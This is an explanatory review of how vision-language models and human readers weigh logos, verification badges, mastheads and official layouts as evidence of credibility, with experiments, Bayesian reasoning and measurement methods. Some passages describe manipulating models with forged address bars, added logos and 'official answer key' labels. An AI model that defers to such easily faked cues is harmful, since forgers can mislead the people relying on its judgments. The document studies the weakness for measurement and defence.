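# Visual authority cues: how vision-language models weigh logos, badges and official formatting as evidence

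## What are visual authority cues, and when are they good evidence?

A visual authority cue is a mark or style, such as a logo, badge, seal or official layout, that suggests a trustworthy origin. Readers use these cues to decide quickly what to believe. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Their input now includes the same cues, because people and software give them news pages, documents, shop listings and social posts as images. Researchers want to know how much weight the models give these cues and how much they should give them.

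In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made images of web pages from six news articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir and a railway. They showed the images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly released vision-language model from Alibaba, and asked it to answer Yes or No to whether this was a credible news source. They measured the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No, so zero means even odds. With the name *Daily Mail* at the top, the pages averaged +1.48, which corresponds to a probability of about 81% for Yes against No. With *National Enquirer* at the top, they averaged −4.59, or about 1%.

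Liao and Cao used the same articles and the same tabloid layout for both newspapers, so this pair is a clean comparison. *The New York Times* scored higher still, at +6.32, but it appeared in a broadsheet layout, so the layout as well as the newspaper's identity could explain why its score differs from the *Enquirer*'s.

It is hard to say whether the model made a mistake. Changing the newspaper's name did not make the report about the reservoir any better or worse. But the question was about the source, and the two newspapers have different reputations, so a person who knew them might well answer differently too. Every page was also fake, in the sense that Liao and Cao had made them all and neither newspaper had published any of them.

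### Four kinds of cue

Mastheads are one member of a larger family. It helps to sort the family by what each cue suggests to a reader.

| Kind | Examples | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logo, masthead, web address | A particular organisation published this |
| Certification | Verification badge, seal, stamp | Somebody has checked the item or its author |
| Attribution | "Official answer key", a named expert | The content comes from someone in a position to know |
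| Format | Broadsheet layout, letterhead, chyron | The item came out of an institution's usual production process |

A verification badge is a mark a platform uses to show that it has checked an account or that the account's holder has paid. These are very different assurances, but the same tick can stand for either. A chyron is the caption strip across the lower part of a television news picture.

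The kinds of cue differ in how much they depend on the picture. An attribution consists of ordinary words, so it survives when someone copies the text into an email, but a letterhead or a broadsheet layout is lost. Outlet identity (which publisher an item appears to come from) can be conveyed by text or by an image. When Liao and Cao hid the newspaper's written name and showed only its logo, the model's answers still separated the outlets broadly by reputation. That is a reason to treat outlet identity as one kind of cue, whether a name, a logo or a web address conveys it.

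Real pages often mix these kinds of cue. A chyron usually carries the channel's logo, so it is both a format cue and an identity cue. Experiments can mix them too. To test format, Liao and Cao compared a broadsheet page with a page styled like the social network X, which included engagement counts and a verification badge. The badge is a certification cue, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the surrounding layout.

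### How a model reads a screenshot

The model in the masthead test consists of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes what each part does.

The software first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into 14-by-14-pixel patches. A screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels yields about 4,000 patches, each big enough for a letter or two of body text. Treating a picture as a sequence of patches goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can classify images very well this way.

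The image encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers, then updates it over 32 layers using information from other patches. In 28 of those layers, a patch draws only on its neighbours, within a window of at most eight by eight patches. In the other four, it draws on the whole image. So the letters of a masthead can combine with one another in any layer, but distant parts of the page, such as the masthead and the last paragraph, can influence each other directly in only four.

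Next, the connecting network joins the vectors of four adjacent patches and projects them into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the length that the 7B language model uses for its words. The 4,000 patches become about 1,000 "visual tokens". *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the 2023 paper that introduced the model LLaVA, shows this step in its barest form. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the encoder's output for an image as Z and multiplies it by a matrix of learned numbers, W:

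H = W · Z

The result, H, is a row of vectors that the language model can process as though they were words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, explains how developers train the later version of this projection. They freeze the encoder and the language model, and adjust only the projection until the language model can reproduce the captions of training images.

The last part is an ordinary language model. In its summary of the Qwen design, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as "simply put in the context of the language model" like any other token. The model processes these vectors along with the user's question and computes a score for every possible next word. Liao and Cao calculated their log-odds by subtracting the score for "No" from the score for "Yes".

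In this design, the masthead, the headline, the names of the people quoted and the address bar all reach the language model as vectors computed from pixels. The model receives no separate signal showing which of them anyone has checked.

Newer models keep this plan and change details. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes a successor that also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve finer visual detail. The encoder remains decisive because the language model can work only with what the encoder preserves. Yang, Tang and colleagues start from that point in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 70 encoders. Some designs drop the encoder and project raw image patches straight into the language model, which then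 has to learn visual processing itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues report in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) that most models still use a pretrained encoder. They predict that designs without one will catch up well within practical training budgets, though considerably later on reading text and writing captions than on diagrams and charts. What the encoder learned beforehand is therefore likely to matter for a while yet for cues made of names and logos.

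### Why models can read text and recognise logos

Much of that prior learning goes back to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Many vision-language models include its image encoder or that of a close relative. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They trained CLIP's two networks together, one to turn images into vectors and the other to turn text into vectors of the same length. The aim was for the vectors of an image and its own caption to point in nearly the same direction.

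Each round of training used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and caption j, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowered that of the billion or so false ones. For image i, it reduced the quantity

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned constant that sets how heavily small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all those in the batch. A matching term asks for the right image given each caption, and the training averages the two.

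Training doesn't specify which part of a picture a network should use. If a caption repeats the title on a book cover, a network that can recognize the title will match the image to its caption more easily, and training rewards it for doing so. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often captions repeat text from their images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. Some 55% of the images contained text, and in about 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words. Painting out the text lowered CLIP's average matching score from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting out areas chosen at random lowered it only to 0.326.

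These figures are partly circular because the makers of LAION-2B used CLIP to score the pairs and dropped those with low scores, so the collection favours pictures that CLIP already matched well to their captions. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models on selected subsets of the data. Models trained on captions that repeated the text in the picture became good at reading text but much worse at understanding images in general. This is convincing evidence that such captions cause the ability to read text.

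The ability is uneven, as one would expect if it depends on what the web contains. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP handled digitally rendered text well but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits. A screenshot of a news page consists largely of rendered text, the kind CLIP handled well.

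Developers then train the models extensively to read documents. Document software traditionally used separate programs for layout, text extraction and charts. The Qwen team instead trained Qwen2.5-VL to handle all three, using artificial documents whose correct transcriptions included the position of each element on the page. For Qwen3-VL, they used about 30 million samples of text in images, about 30 million more artificial samples in additional languages, and 3 million PDF files from the web. This training covers letterheads and tables as well as words.

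The network itself reads the text in an image. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared a model's internal values for photographs with and without their text, and identified the directions in those values that carried the difference. Deleting a few of these directions lowered a small Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on questions about text by up to 70 percentage points. That drop would be hard to explain if a separate tool were supplying the words as typed text.

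Logos get their meaning in a similar way, since a swoosh or a pair of golden arches repeatedly appears beside its owner's name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, what text they could see in various logos. The models were right at least 99.5% of the time on logos made of words. On logos with no words, they reported text in 53% to 66% of cases, typically the brand's name. Shown the golden arches alone, models answered "McDonald's" and often reported that the word was visible. Telling them to report only what they could read did not eliminate the error. In such cases, the model recalls the name from its training when it sees the symbol, along with whatever else it associates with that name.

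### When a cue is good evidence

How much should a logo count? Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. A cue supports authenticity in proportion to the ratio

P(cue | genuine) / P(cue | fake)

that is, how often genuine items carry the cue, divided by how often fakes do. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio. Multiply the odds that held before seeing the cue by this ratio, and the product is the odds that hold afterwards.

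As an invented example, take 100 genuine items and 100 fakes, so that the odds start out even. Suppose 90 of the genuine items and 30 of the fakes carry a certain logo. The logo is then 3 times as common on genuine items as on fakes, and an item that carries it has a 90 in 120, or 75%, chance of being genuine. Now suppose forgers put in more effort and 80 of the fakes carry the logo. The ratio drops to 1.125, and the chance drops to 90 in 170, or 53%. The logo is now very weak evidence that an item is genuine, even though it looks the same and the genuine publisher has changed nothing.

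A missing logo is also evidence. In the first version of the example, 10 genuine items and 70 fakes lack the logo, so an item without it has only a 12.5% chance of being genuine. Here the logo's absence is stronger evidence than its presence. The chance that an item is genuine also depends on the starting odds. If only one item in ten were genuine, the same logo with the same ratio of 3 would raise the chance from 10% to just 25%.

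The likelihood ratios of two cues can be multiplied only if the cues vary independently among genuine items and among fakes, and authority cues seldom do. Someone who copies a newspaper's page template gets the logo, typeface and layout together, so a reader or model that treats these as three separate signs of authenticity counts the same evidence three times.

On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding, so a ratio of 3 adds 1.10 and a ratio of 1.125 adds 0.12. Liao and Cao's two tabloid mastheads were 6.07 apart on this scale, so the odds of a "yes" differed by a factor of about 430. The size of these gaps depends heavily on wording. The gap between the highest and lowest of their eight outlets was 10.92 when the question used the word "credible" and 3.30 in a version about trust. The direction of the effect is solid, but the factor of 430 doesn't measure the model's confidence in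 its answer.

By this standard, deferring to a cue can be reasonable. Liao and Cao consider most of the model's preference among newspapers warranted because it broadly follows professional ratings of the outlets. A reader who has only ten seconds and recognises the masthead is right to use it as evidence.

A visual cue is weaker evidence when it is easy to copy, because a larger share of fakes will carry it. News branding takes almost no effort to reproduce in an image, and the copy may not even have to be good. The models that Li and colleagues tested still supplied brand names when the logos were blurred, rotated or partly covered. How often a cue is faked also depends on whether forgers have a motive. A village council's letterhead is as easy to copy as a ministry's, but it is probably better evidence because few people bother to fake it. More people would if readers and models came to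 rely on it for something valuable.

A cue can also be irrelevant to the question. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, found that adding logos and symbols to photographs could change how models classified the person shown. Medical symbols, for instance, pushed the answer towards "senior", though they are not evidence of the person's age. They trace this effect to the abundance of branding in web data.

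Some cases are subtler because whether a newspaper published an article and whether the article is true are different questions. A logo is evidence that the article is true only insofar as it is evidence that the newspaper published it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the paper's real articles are accurate and 20% of the fakes are. If the logo leaves a 75% chance that the article is authentic, the chance that it is accurate is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 76%. With the widely copied logo, it is about 60%. Liao and Cao asked about the source, so the masthead was relevant. If someone took the same answer as a verdict on the article's accuracy, they would be applying it to a question Liao and Cao didn't ask.

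Finally, better evidence can outweigh a cue. The most obvious kind is content evidence, which is what a document offers to support its claims, such as named sources, records, figures and consistency. Suppose an article has a logo that makes it 75% likely to be genuine, but it gets the date of an election wrong, an error found in 2% of genuine articles and 20% of fakes. The error has a likelihood ratio of one tenth. If errors and logos vary independently, the odds that the article is genuine fall from 3 to 0.3, and the probability falls to 23%. A reader who still trusts the article because of its logo is making a mistake, even though the logo is some evidence that it is genuine.

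### Displayed and verified cues

How good a cue is as evidence depends on how easily a fake can carry it, and that depends largely on whether somebody has verified the cue or it is merely displayed. When a person opens a newspaper's site, the browser connects to the web address and checks the site's certificate, so a forger cannot easily make it display the real address above a false page. In a screenshot, the address bar is only part of the image, and a forger can draw any address there. Liao and Cao made one that read nytimes.com and placed it over a page with a generic masthead. They describe the cue in their experiments as "a rendered identity, not a verifiable provenance signal".

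Badges work the same way. Inside a platform's own app, the tick beside a name comes from the platform's records, but anyone can add a tick to a picture of a post.

A vision-language model that receives only a screenshot can judge it only from the displayed cues and what the model learned in training. Verification needs a second source that the forger does not control. A system might look for the article on the newspaper's own site, ask the platform about the account, or inspect a provenance credential, which is cryptographically signed data that records who made or edited a file. Such a check raises the ratio by letting fewer fakes through. If it passes 90% of genuine items and one fake in a thousand (invented numbers again), the ratio is 900, and even odds become a 99.9% chance that the item is genuine.

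Even a verified cue is evidence only of what somebody checked. A paid badge on an account confirms a payment. A confirmed masthead shows who published an article. In the invented example above, 95% of the newspaper's real articles were accurate, so an article confirmed to come from the newspaper still has a one in twenty chance of being wrong.

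## How much do people rely on logos, badges and layout?

In most experiments, adding a publisher's logo or a verification badge to a post barely changes how much people believe it. Yet people often mention such cues when researchers ask how they judge what they read online, and the cues do influence them in some conditions. The results depend largely on what other information readers have and on the exact question researchers ask.

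### What readers notice

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to each judge the credibility of two live websites and comment on them. The 100 sites covered ten subjects, including news, health and finance. The researchers sorted the 2,440 comments by topic and found that 46.1% mentioned what they called "design look", which covers layout, typography, font size and colour. Only 14.3% mentioned the accuracy of the information, 14.1% the site's name or reputation, and 8.8% the identity of whoever ran it.

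Appearance came up most often for finance sites (54.6%), compared with 39.6% for news sites. In a companion study, 15 health and finance experts assessed the same sites in their own fields. They cared far less about appearance and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

These percentages count mentions. Fogg and colleagues didn't alter any site's design, so their data can't show how much a better layout would have raised ratings. The comments do show that people paid attention mostly to things a forger can copy.

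The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that professional fact-checkers leave a page to check it, while other readers stay and judge its appearance. By leaving, readers can find evidence that the page's maker doesn't control, which they can't get by studying the layout.

The Stanford team also ran into a contradiction. Earlier in 2002, in a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, people had claimed that certain features, such as a privacy policy, were vital to a site's credibility. When people judged real sites, fewer than 1% of their comments mentioned a privacy policy. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, a short paper from 2003, explains the mismatch with a simple formula:

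prominence × interpretation = impact on credibility

Prominence is the likelihood that a person notices an element of the page. Interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the person then gives it. The pollsters had brought up the privacy policy themselves, so their respondents only had to interpret it, but visitors to a real site had to notice it first and almost never did.

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a cue has no effect if either is zero. Suppose one reader in ten notices a seal, and noticing it raises a reader's rating by two points. The average rating then rises by only 0.2 points, although a survey that asked everyone about the seal would suggest a much larger effect.

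Fogg thinks that the reader's involvement, meaning the motivation and ability to scrutinise a page, may affect prominence more than any other factor. His theory predicts that more involved readers will notice more of everything, including surface features. This is how it explains why typing errors in a 1999 experiment damaged a page's credibility more when people needed the information more urgently.

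A theory in which both noticing and interpretation can vary freely can explain almost any result after the fact. If a badge has no effect, people may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed it and thought it meaningless. An experimenter has to measure noticing separately to tell which happened, as later research on badges did.

### The shortcuts behind a judgment

According to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), readers interpret a seal or a newspaper layout favourably because it triggers heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "experts' statements can be trusted". In this model, a feature of the technology presents a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic, and the heuristic leads to a judgment about the content's quality and so its credibility. The name comes from four groups of features: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and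 navigability.

Two of the heuristics apply directly to visual authority cues. Under the authority heuristic, people trust content more when they see that it comes from an expert or an official body. Under the "old-media" heuristic, they trust a website more when it looks like a newspaper, because they associate newspapers with strict editorial standards. Sundar expects a site that resembles broadcast media to seem less credible. By that reasoning, a chyron could lower an item's credibility, though a viewer who recognised the channel might apply the authority heuristic and trust the item more.

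Support for the old-media heuristic is indirect. Sundar proposed it to explain several studies in which college-age participants rated text, with or without pictures, above audio and video. Those studies compared different media, so they don't show what a newspaper layout adds to a page of text.

A reader can use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, carefully and deliberately while studying the content. Sundar describes heuristics as generalisations that people refine with experience. A heuristic operates only if the cue is available when the person decides, the rule comes to mind, and the rule suits the situation.

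Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, proposed the reputation heuristic, in which people judge a site by whether they recognise its name instead of by its content. Researchers often pair it with an endorsement heuristic, in which people believe what others seem to believe. Both suggest that logos and badges should work well as signs of credibility, because a logo shows a name that people may recognise and a badge used to mark accounts that a platform considered important.

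### Publisher logos on real headlines

Facebook and YouTube have tried to help readers judge news by giving them more information about its source. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested this idea on 24 real headlines, half true and half false, formatted as Facebook posts. They randomly assigned 562 Americans to see one of three versions. One showed no publisher, another showed the publisher's web address in small grey type, and the last added a large banner with the publisher's logo.

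Neither the address nor the banner significantly affected how accurate people thought the headlines were or how well they told true headlines from false ones. Dias and colleagues then compared the banner with the grey address alone in a larger sample of 1,845 people and again found no effect. Adding a logo didn't make headlines from mainstream outlets more believable or those from misinformation sites less believable.

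The researchers suspected that the headlines had already given readers most of what the logos could add. They asked 250 other people how much they trusted each publisher, and compared the answers with the accuracy ratings from people who had seen the headlines without a publisher. The two correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Headlines from distrusted sites mostly looked implausible even without the publisher's name. In Bayesian terms, the headline and the name largely provide the same evidence, so a reader who has already used the headline gains little from the name.

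Across a broader set of 600 popular headlines from 60 publishers, the correlation was lower, at 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. In a fair number of cases, then, a headline's plausibility didn't match its publisher's reputation. Most of these were plausible headlines from distrusted sites.

Dias and colleagues asked 2,007 people to rate 30 headlines each, with or without the publisher's web address in bold underneath. Naming the publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted publishers and raised belief in implausible headlines from mainstream ones. It had little effect on the other headlines. Within each group of publishers, the change in belief from naming the source was more negative for more plausible headlines, with correlations of about −0.4.

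Part of that correlation is probably an artefact. The ratings from people who saw no publisher serve as both the measure of plausibility and the baseline for the change, so a chance error in them shifts measured plausibility and measured change in opposite directions. But chance errors wouldn't explain why seeing the publisher mainly lowered ratings for distrusted publishers and raised them for trusted ones, so it still looks right that reputation matters when it disagrees with the content.

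Judging headlines by their publisher can lead readers to doubt true ones. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 headlines from distrusted sites that participants had found plausible. They judged 65 entirely true, found some falsehood in 34, and could not determine whether the other 21 were true. A reader who distrusted all 120 because of their publisher would doubt about two true headlines for every one that contained a falsehood.

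### Outlets that don't exist

A forger can also invent a newspaper. *Distrust in name only* (Clemm) describes the "Denver Guardian", whose name resembled those of two real newspapers. Its made-up story about a dead FBI agent who had been investigating Hillary Clinton got half a million shares on Facebook.

Clemm and a colleague, Paul Bauer, showed 1,980 Germans the same report about refugees' families. It was true but little known, so most participants would have had no independent way to judge it. Half saw it attributed to *Tagesschau*, the public broadcaster's news programme that published it, and half to "Nachrichten 360" ("News 360"), an outlet the researchers made up. Participants believed the *Tagesschau* version more, but only by slightly over 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

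The researchers also asked people directly how much they trusted each outlet. *Tagesschau* scored 1.2 points higher than the invented outlet on a five-point scale. That gap is 30% of the scale's four-point range, while the gap in belief was about 10% of the six-point range of its seven-point scale. People distinguished between the outlets much more when they rated the names than when they judged a report that carried one of them.

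*Believing and sharing information by fake sources* (Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2020), the published version of this research, also varied whether an outlet's earlier reports had matched the reader's attitudes. People were more likely to believe a report from an outlet whose earlier reports they had agreed with, but only if the outlet was fake. This is plausibly because a well-known broadcaster already has a reputation that a few agreeable reports don't change, while an unknown outlet can gain one from them.

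Readers' attitudes can matter more than the outlet even without such a history. Clemm von Hohenberg (2018), in *People rely on their attitudes more than the source*, reports an experiment from the 2017 German election campaign in which political attitudes influenced whether people thought a Facebook news story was accurate far more than the source's reputation did. For three of the four stories, naming a fringe source instead of a mainstream one made no difference to whether people believed them.

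### Badges when they confirmed identity

Research on verification badges began by asking people about them. In *Tweeting is Believing?*, Morris, Counts and colleagues (2012) surveyed Twitter users about how 32 features of tweets affect credibility, then ran two experiments. According to a summary by the journalism publication Nieman Lab, the features that people associated with high credibility mostly concerned the author, such as influence and expertise on the topic. A default profile picture or non-standard grammar counted against a tweet. Respondents also rated the verification badge as important, but the researchers didn't include it in their controlled experiment.

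Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) ran the missing test in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* At the time, Twitter's badge meant that the company had confirmed who owned an account, not that its posts were true. The researchers showed each of 2,041 Americans one mock tweet, which might be a restaurant review or a warning about coffee, soda fountains or grocery prices. The author's name appeared with the usual tick, with the words "Verified account", or with neither. To avoid hinting at the study's purpose, they asked participants whether the tweet would change what they did, for example by making them more likely to eat at the restaurant.

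Of those who saw the tick, 53.1% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark. After adjusting for the tweet's content, the tick multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.31. From a starting point of 51%, that interval runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so a large effect is very unlikely but a small one is possible. An earlier study with 748 participants also found no effect.

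Willingness to act is an imperfect measure of belief. Someone who drinks one cup of coffee a day can believe a warning about four cups and change nothing. This complicates comparisons between tweets and may have hidden a small effect of the badge. But Vaidya and colleagues also asked whether people would share the information, and the badge made no significant difference there either.

They also tested whether participants had noticed the tick. After the main questions, participants saw two versions of their tweet and had to pick the one they'd seen earlier. About 53% of those who had seen the tick recalled it with at least some confidence, and it didn't appear to matter more to them than to the others. So the tick's low prominence can't be the whole explanation. Most participants (74.3%) also defined the tick correctly before reading Twitter's definition, and only 5.9% said it marked a more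 trustworthy source.

The gap between this result and the 2012 survey looks much like the one over privacy policies. When people explained their decision in their own words, 70.7% named the content of the tweet as the most important factor and only 1.4% mentioned the badge or its absence. After Vaidya and colleagues drew attention to the badge, 45.4% mentioned it. Some may have realised that it mattered to them, and others may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

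Emily Vraga and Stephanie Edgerly reached a similar conclusion about news organisations. The tick did not change how credible people found the information or the organisation sharing it, according to George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019). Whether the source agreed with the reader's politics mattered more.

The study by Vaidya and colleagues does not rule out that badges influence people, because it used invented accounts, such as "Science Facts", and uncontroversial subjects. People who have never heard of "Science Facts" learn little from confirmation that the account is genuine, but such confirmation could matter much more for an account in the name of a well-known scientist or the local fire brigade.

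### Badges after they went on sale

The badge's meaning then changed. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta . . . but I’m not John Travolta*, tracked the rules of eight social media platforms from April 2022 to August 2023. The platforms had similar policies at first. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company soon began selling badges. Verified impostors quickly appeared, and Twitter paused the scheme after two days, then relaunched it in December with a phone number check.

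| Platform and period | Who could get a badge | Main check | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter and Facebook, before October 2022 | Well-known people and organisations | Government identity document | Free |
| Twitter, from December 2022 | Anyone | Phone number | Monthly fee |
| Facebook, from February 2023 | Anyone | Government identity document | Monthly fee |

Until April 2023, Twitter's old and new badges looked the same on posts, and readers could tell them apart only by opening the account's profile page. An impostor can get a badge backed by a phone number far more easily than one backed by an identity document, so the tick became much weaker evidence of who was writing.

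Powers and colleagues showed 1,600 American adults two contradictory posts, only one of which had a badge. In one pair, two accounts claimed to be the same town's police department, and one warned of a bomb threat while the other called the reports false. In the other pair, two doctors disagreed about whether coffee was linked to a disease. The researchers chose at random which account got the badge, so if people had ignored it, the two accounts would have done about equally well.

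When two similar accounts posted contradictory claims, 43.9% of participants thought the verified account was probably or definitely right, 24.1% favoured the unverified one, and 32.1% thought that either could be right. The difference from the single-tweet experiment makes sense, because a reader can judge one restaurant review by what it says. When two posts contradict each other, the reader has very little besides the badge to go on, so even a weak cue can tip the decision.

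Powers and colleagues call "either" the correct answer, since a verified account can post falsehoods. That seems too strict for the police pair. At most one of those accounts could be the real department, so a badge that confirmed identity would be good evidence of which to believe. It would be much weaker evidence in the doctor pair, because two real doctors can disagree. Participants leaned more towards the verified account in the police pair, with odds about 1.6 times as high, which suggests some used the badge sensibly.

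They were less sensitive to what an account needed to get the badge. Half of the participants saw the posts as tweets and half as Facebook posts. The verified account persuaded 43.8% of the Twitter group and 44.0% of the Facebook group, although only Facebook still checked identity documents. Many people apparently knew something about this difference but didn't apply it to the posts. When Powers and colleagues asked how verification worked, 56.0% of the Twitter group mentioned payment and 25.1% said that the company confirmed identity. In the Facebook group, 54.2% mentioned confirmation of identity.

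The researchers then gave each participant an invented verification policy and asked about the same posts again. This time, about three quarters favoured the verified account. The questions themselves may have caused much of that increase by drawing attention to verification. Comparisons between the policies are more reliable because everyone had answered the same questions.

When the policy required a government document, 78.0% favoured the verified account, compared with 72.0% when a phone number or email address was enough. Limiting badges to well-known accounts had a larger effect, with 80.8% favouring the verified account, compared with 69.3% when anyone could get a badge. Charging for badges made no significant difference to belief, although only 43.1% found a paid policy acceptable, compared with 64.0% for a free one. The effects of eligibility and identity checks were modest, even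 though readers had been shown the rules.

### A yardstick for models

These experiments give a rough baseline for judging how strongly a vision-language model reacts to the same kinds of cue.

| Cue | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logo banner on a real headline (Dias and colleagues) | Accuracy of the headline | No significant effect |
| Real broadcaster's name instead of an invented one (Clemm) | Truth of one report | About 10% of the scale |
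| The same two names (Clemm) | Trust in the outlet | 30% of the scale |
| Tick on a single tweet (Vaidya and colleagues) | Willingness to act on it | 53.1% with, 51.2% without |
| Tick on one of two conflicting posts (Powers and colleagues) | Which post was right | 43.9% for verified, 24.1% for unverified |

The tick on a single tweet had an effect of about 0.07 in log-odds. When people chose between conflicting posts, the verified account was ahead by a factor of 1.82, or 0.60 in log-odds. For the model that Liao and Cao tested, the gap between two tabloid mastheads on the same articles was 6.07 in log-odds.

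This doesn't show that the model is a hundred times more gullible than a person. Liao and Cao asked whether the page was a credible news source, and people also separate outlets more sharply when the question is about the outlet. *Tagesschau*'s lead over an invented outlet was three times as large, as a share of the scale, when Germans rated their trust in the two names as when they judged the report itself. A fair comparison would ask people and the model the same question about the same items. It would include items whose content and publisher give conflicting signals, since a publisher's name affected people most in those cases.

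## How can a model's reliance on a cue be measured?

To measure how much a model relies on a cue, researchers change the cue, keep the rest of the image the same and record how much the answer changes. Two images that are identical except for the cue under test form a counterfactual pair. Liao and Cao made such a pair from two copies of the same report in the same layout, each with a different tabloid's name above it.

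Ordinary images can't replace these pairs, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *CounterCount* (2026) tested sixteen vision-language models on counting the parts of familiar subjects. Accuracy was 91.6% when the pictures showed the usual number of parts and 49.5% when they showed an unusual number, and most of the wrong answers on the unusual pictures gave the usual number. The models could often have answered from memory on the ordinary pictures. Similarly, a model that used only logos could do well on a collection of real news pages if the reputable outlets in it also had the better-sourced articles.

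### Crossing the cue with the evidence

A counterfactual pair shows whether a cue matters, but not whether it matters more than the content. To compare the two, researchers use a two-by-two design that combines a strong or weak cue with strong or weak content evidence.

Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each of six articles, with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version named its sources and cited public records, while the other used anonymous "sources say" phrases and sensational wording. They placed each version under four trusted and four distrusted outlets, which made 96 images.

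For each image they computed the log-odds of a Yes from the model's scores, z, for the two words. To turn its scores into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels out of their ratio:

log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = z(Yes) − z(No)

These are the average log-odds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the differences along each row and column:

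| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 | 3.29 |
| Distrusted outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 | 3.21 |
| Outlet effect | 5.87 | 5.79 | |

The outlet effect averages 5.83 and the content effect 3.25. The Source-Override Index divides one by the other:

|β_cue| / |β_content| = 5.83 / 3.25 = 1.79

Each β is one factor's estimated effect in a regression. Liao and Cao standardised both factors, so the values they report, 2.92 and 1.62, are half of those above, but the ratio is the same. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.41 to 2.36, so the outlet clearly had a larger effect than the sourcing in this test.

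A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). A poorly sourced article from a trusted outlet scored +1.58, or about an 83% probability of Yes. A well-sourced article from a distrusted outlet scored −1.00, or about 27%. When the outlet and the sourcing pointed in opposite directions, the answer matched the outlet.

Raw log-odds are hard to compare between models because some models produce larger scores overall. The index removes that difference because it is a ratio, but it also depends on the contrasts the experimenter picks. Reuters and *The Guardian* were only 1.38 apart in Liao and Cao's main test, so an experiment on those two outlets would have given a much smaller index. A smaller difference in sourcing would have given a larger index, and the index grows without limit as the content effect nears zero. Researchers should therefore always report both effects alongside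 their ratio.

The result also depends on the choice of scale. When all four cells are converted to probabilities, the outlet effect averages 77 percentage points and the content effect 21, a ratio of about 3.7. Neither scale is wrong, but an index of 1.79 doesn't mean that the outlet moved the probability of a Yes 1.79 times as far as the content did.

Layout is a confound here too, because all the trusted outlets appeared as broadsheets and all the distrusted ones as tabloids. On pages with no masthead, the two layouts differed by 0.99. If layout adds the same amount when a masthead is present, the outlets account for about 4.84 of the 5.83, and the index falls to 1.49. The index is still above 1, so the main finding probably holds.

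### Ruling out other explanations

A logo adds a mark of a certain size and colour to a page and also names a particular organisation. Testing a logo for an invented outlet helps to separate these effects. If the invented logo raises credibility as much as a real one, the model is responding to the presence of a logo and not to the outlet's reputation.

For labels, the equivalent control is a neutral label of the same size in the same place. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) compared cards headed "Official answer key" with otherwise identical cards headed "Alternative answer". Without the neutral card, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the word "official" had swayed the model or whether any second answer would have.

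A mark can also change an answer by covering something important. To check for this, Qraitem and colleagues masked the area where the mark would go and kept an image only if the model still classified it correctly. For a news page, the same check would be to replace the logo with a blank patch and see whether the model can still answer questions about the article.

Editing software can leave traces of its own. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, therefore define reliance as a difference between two edits:

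reliance = error after a misleading edit − error after a matched control edit

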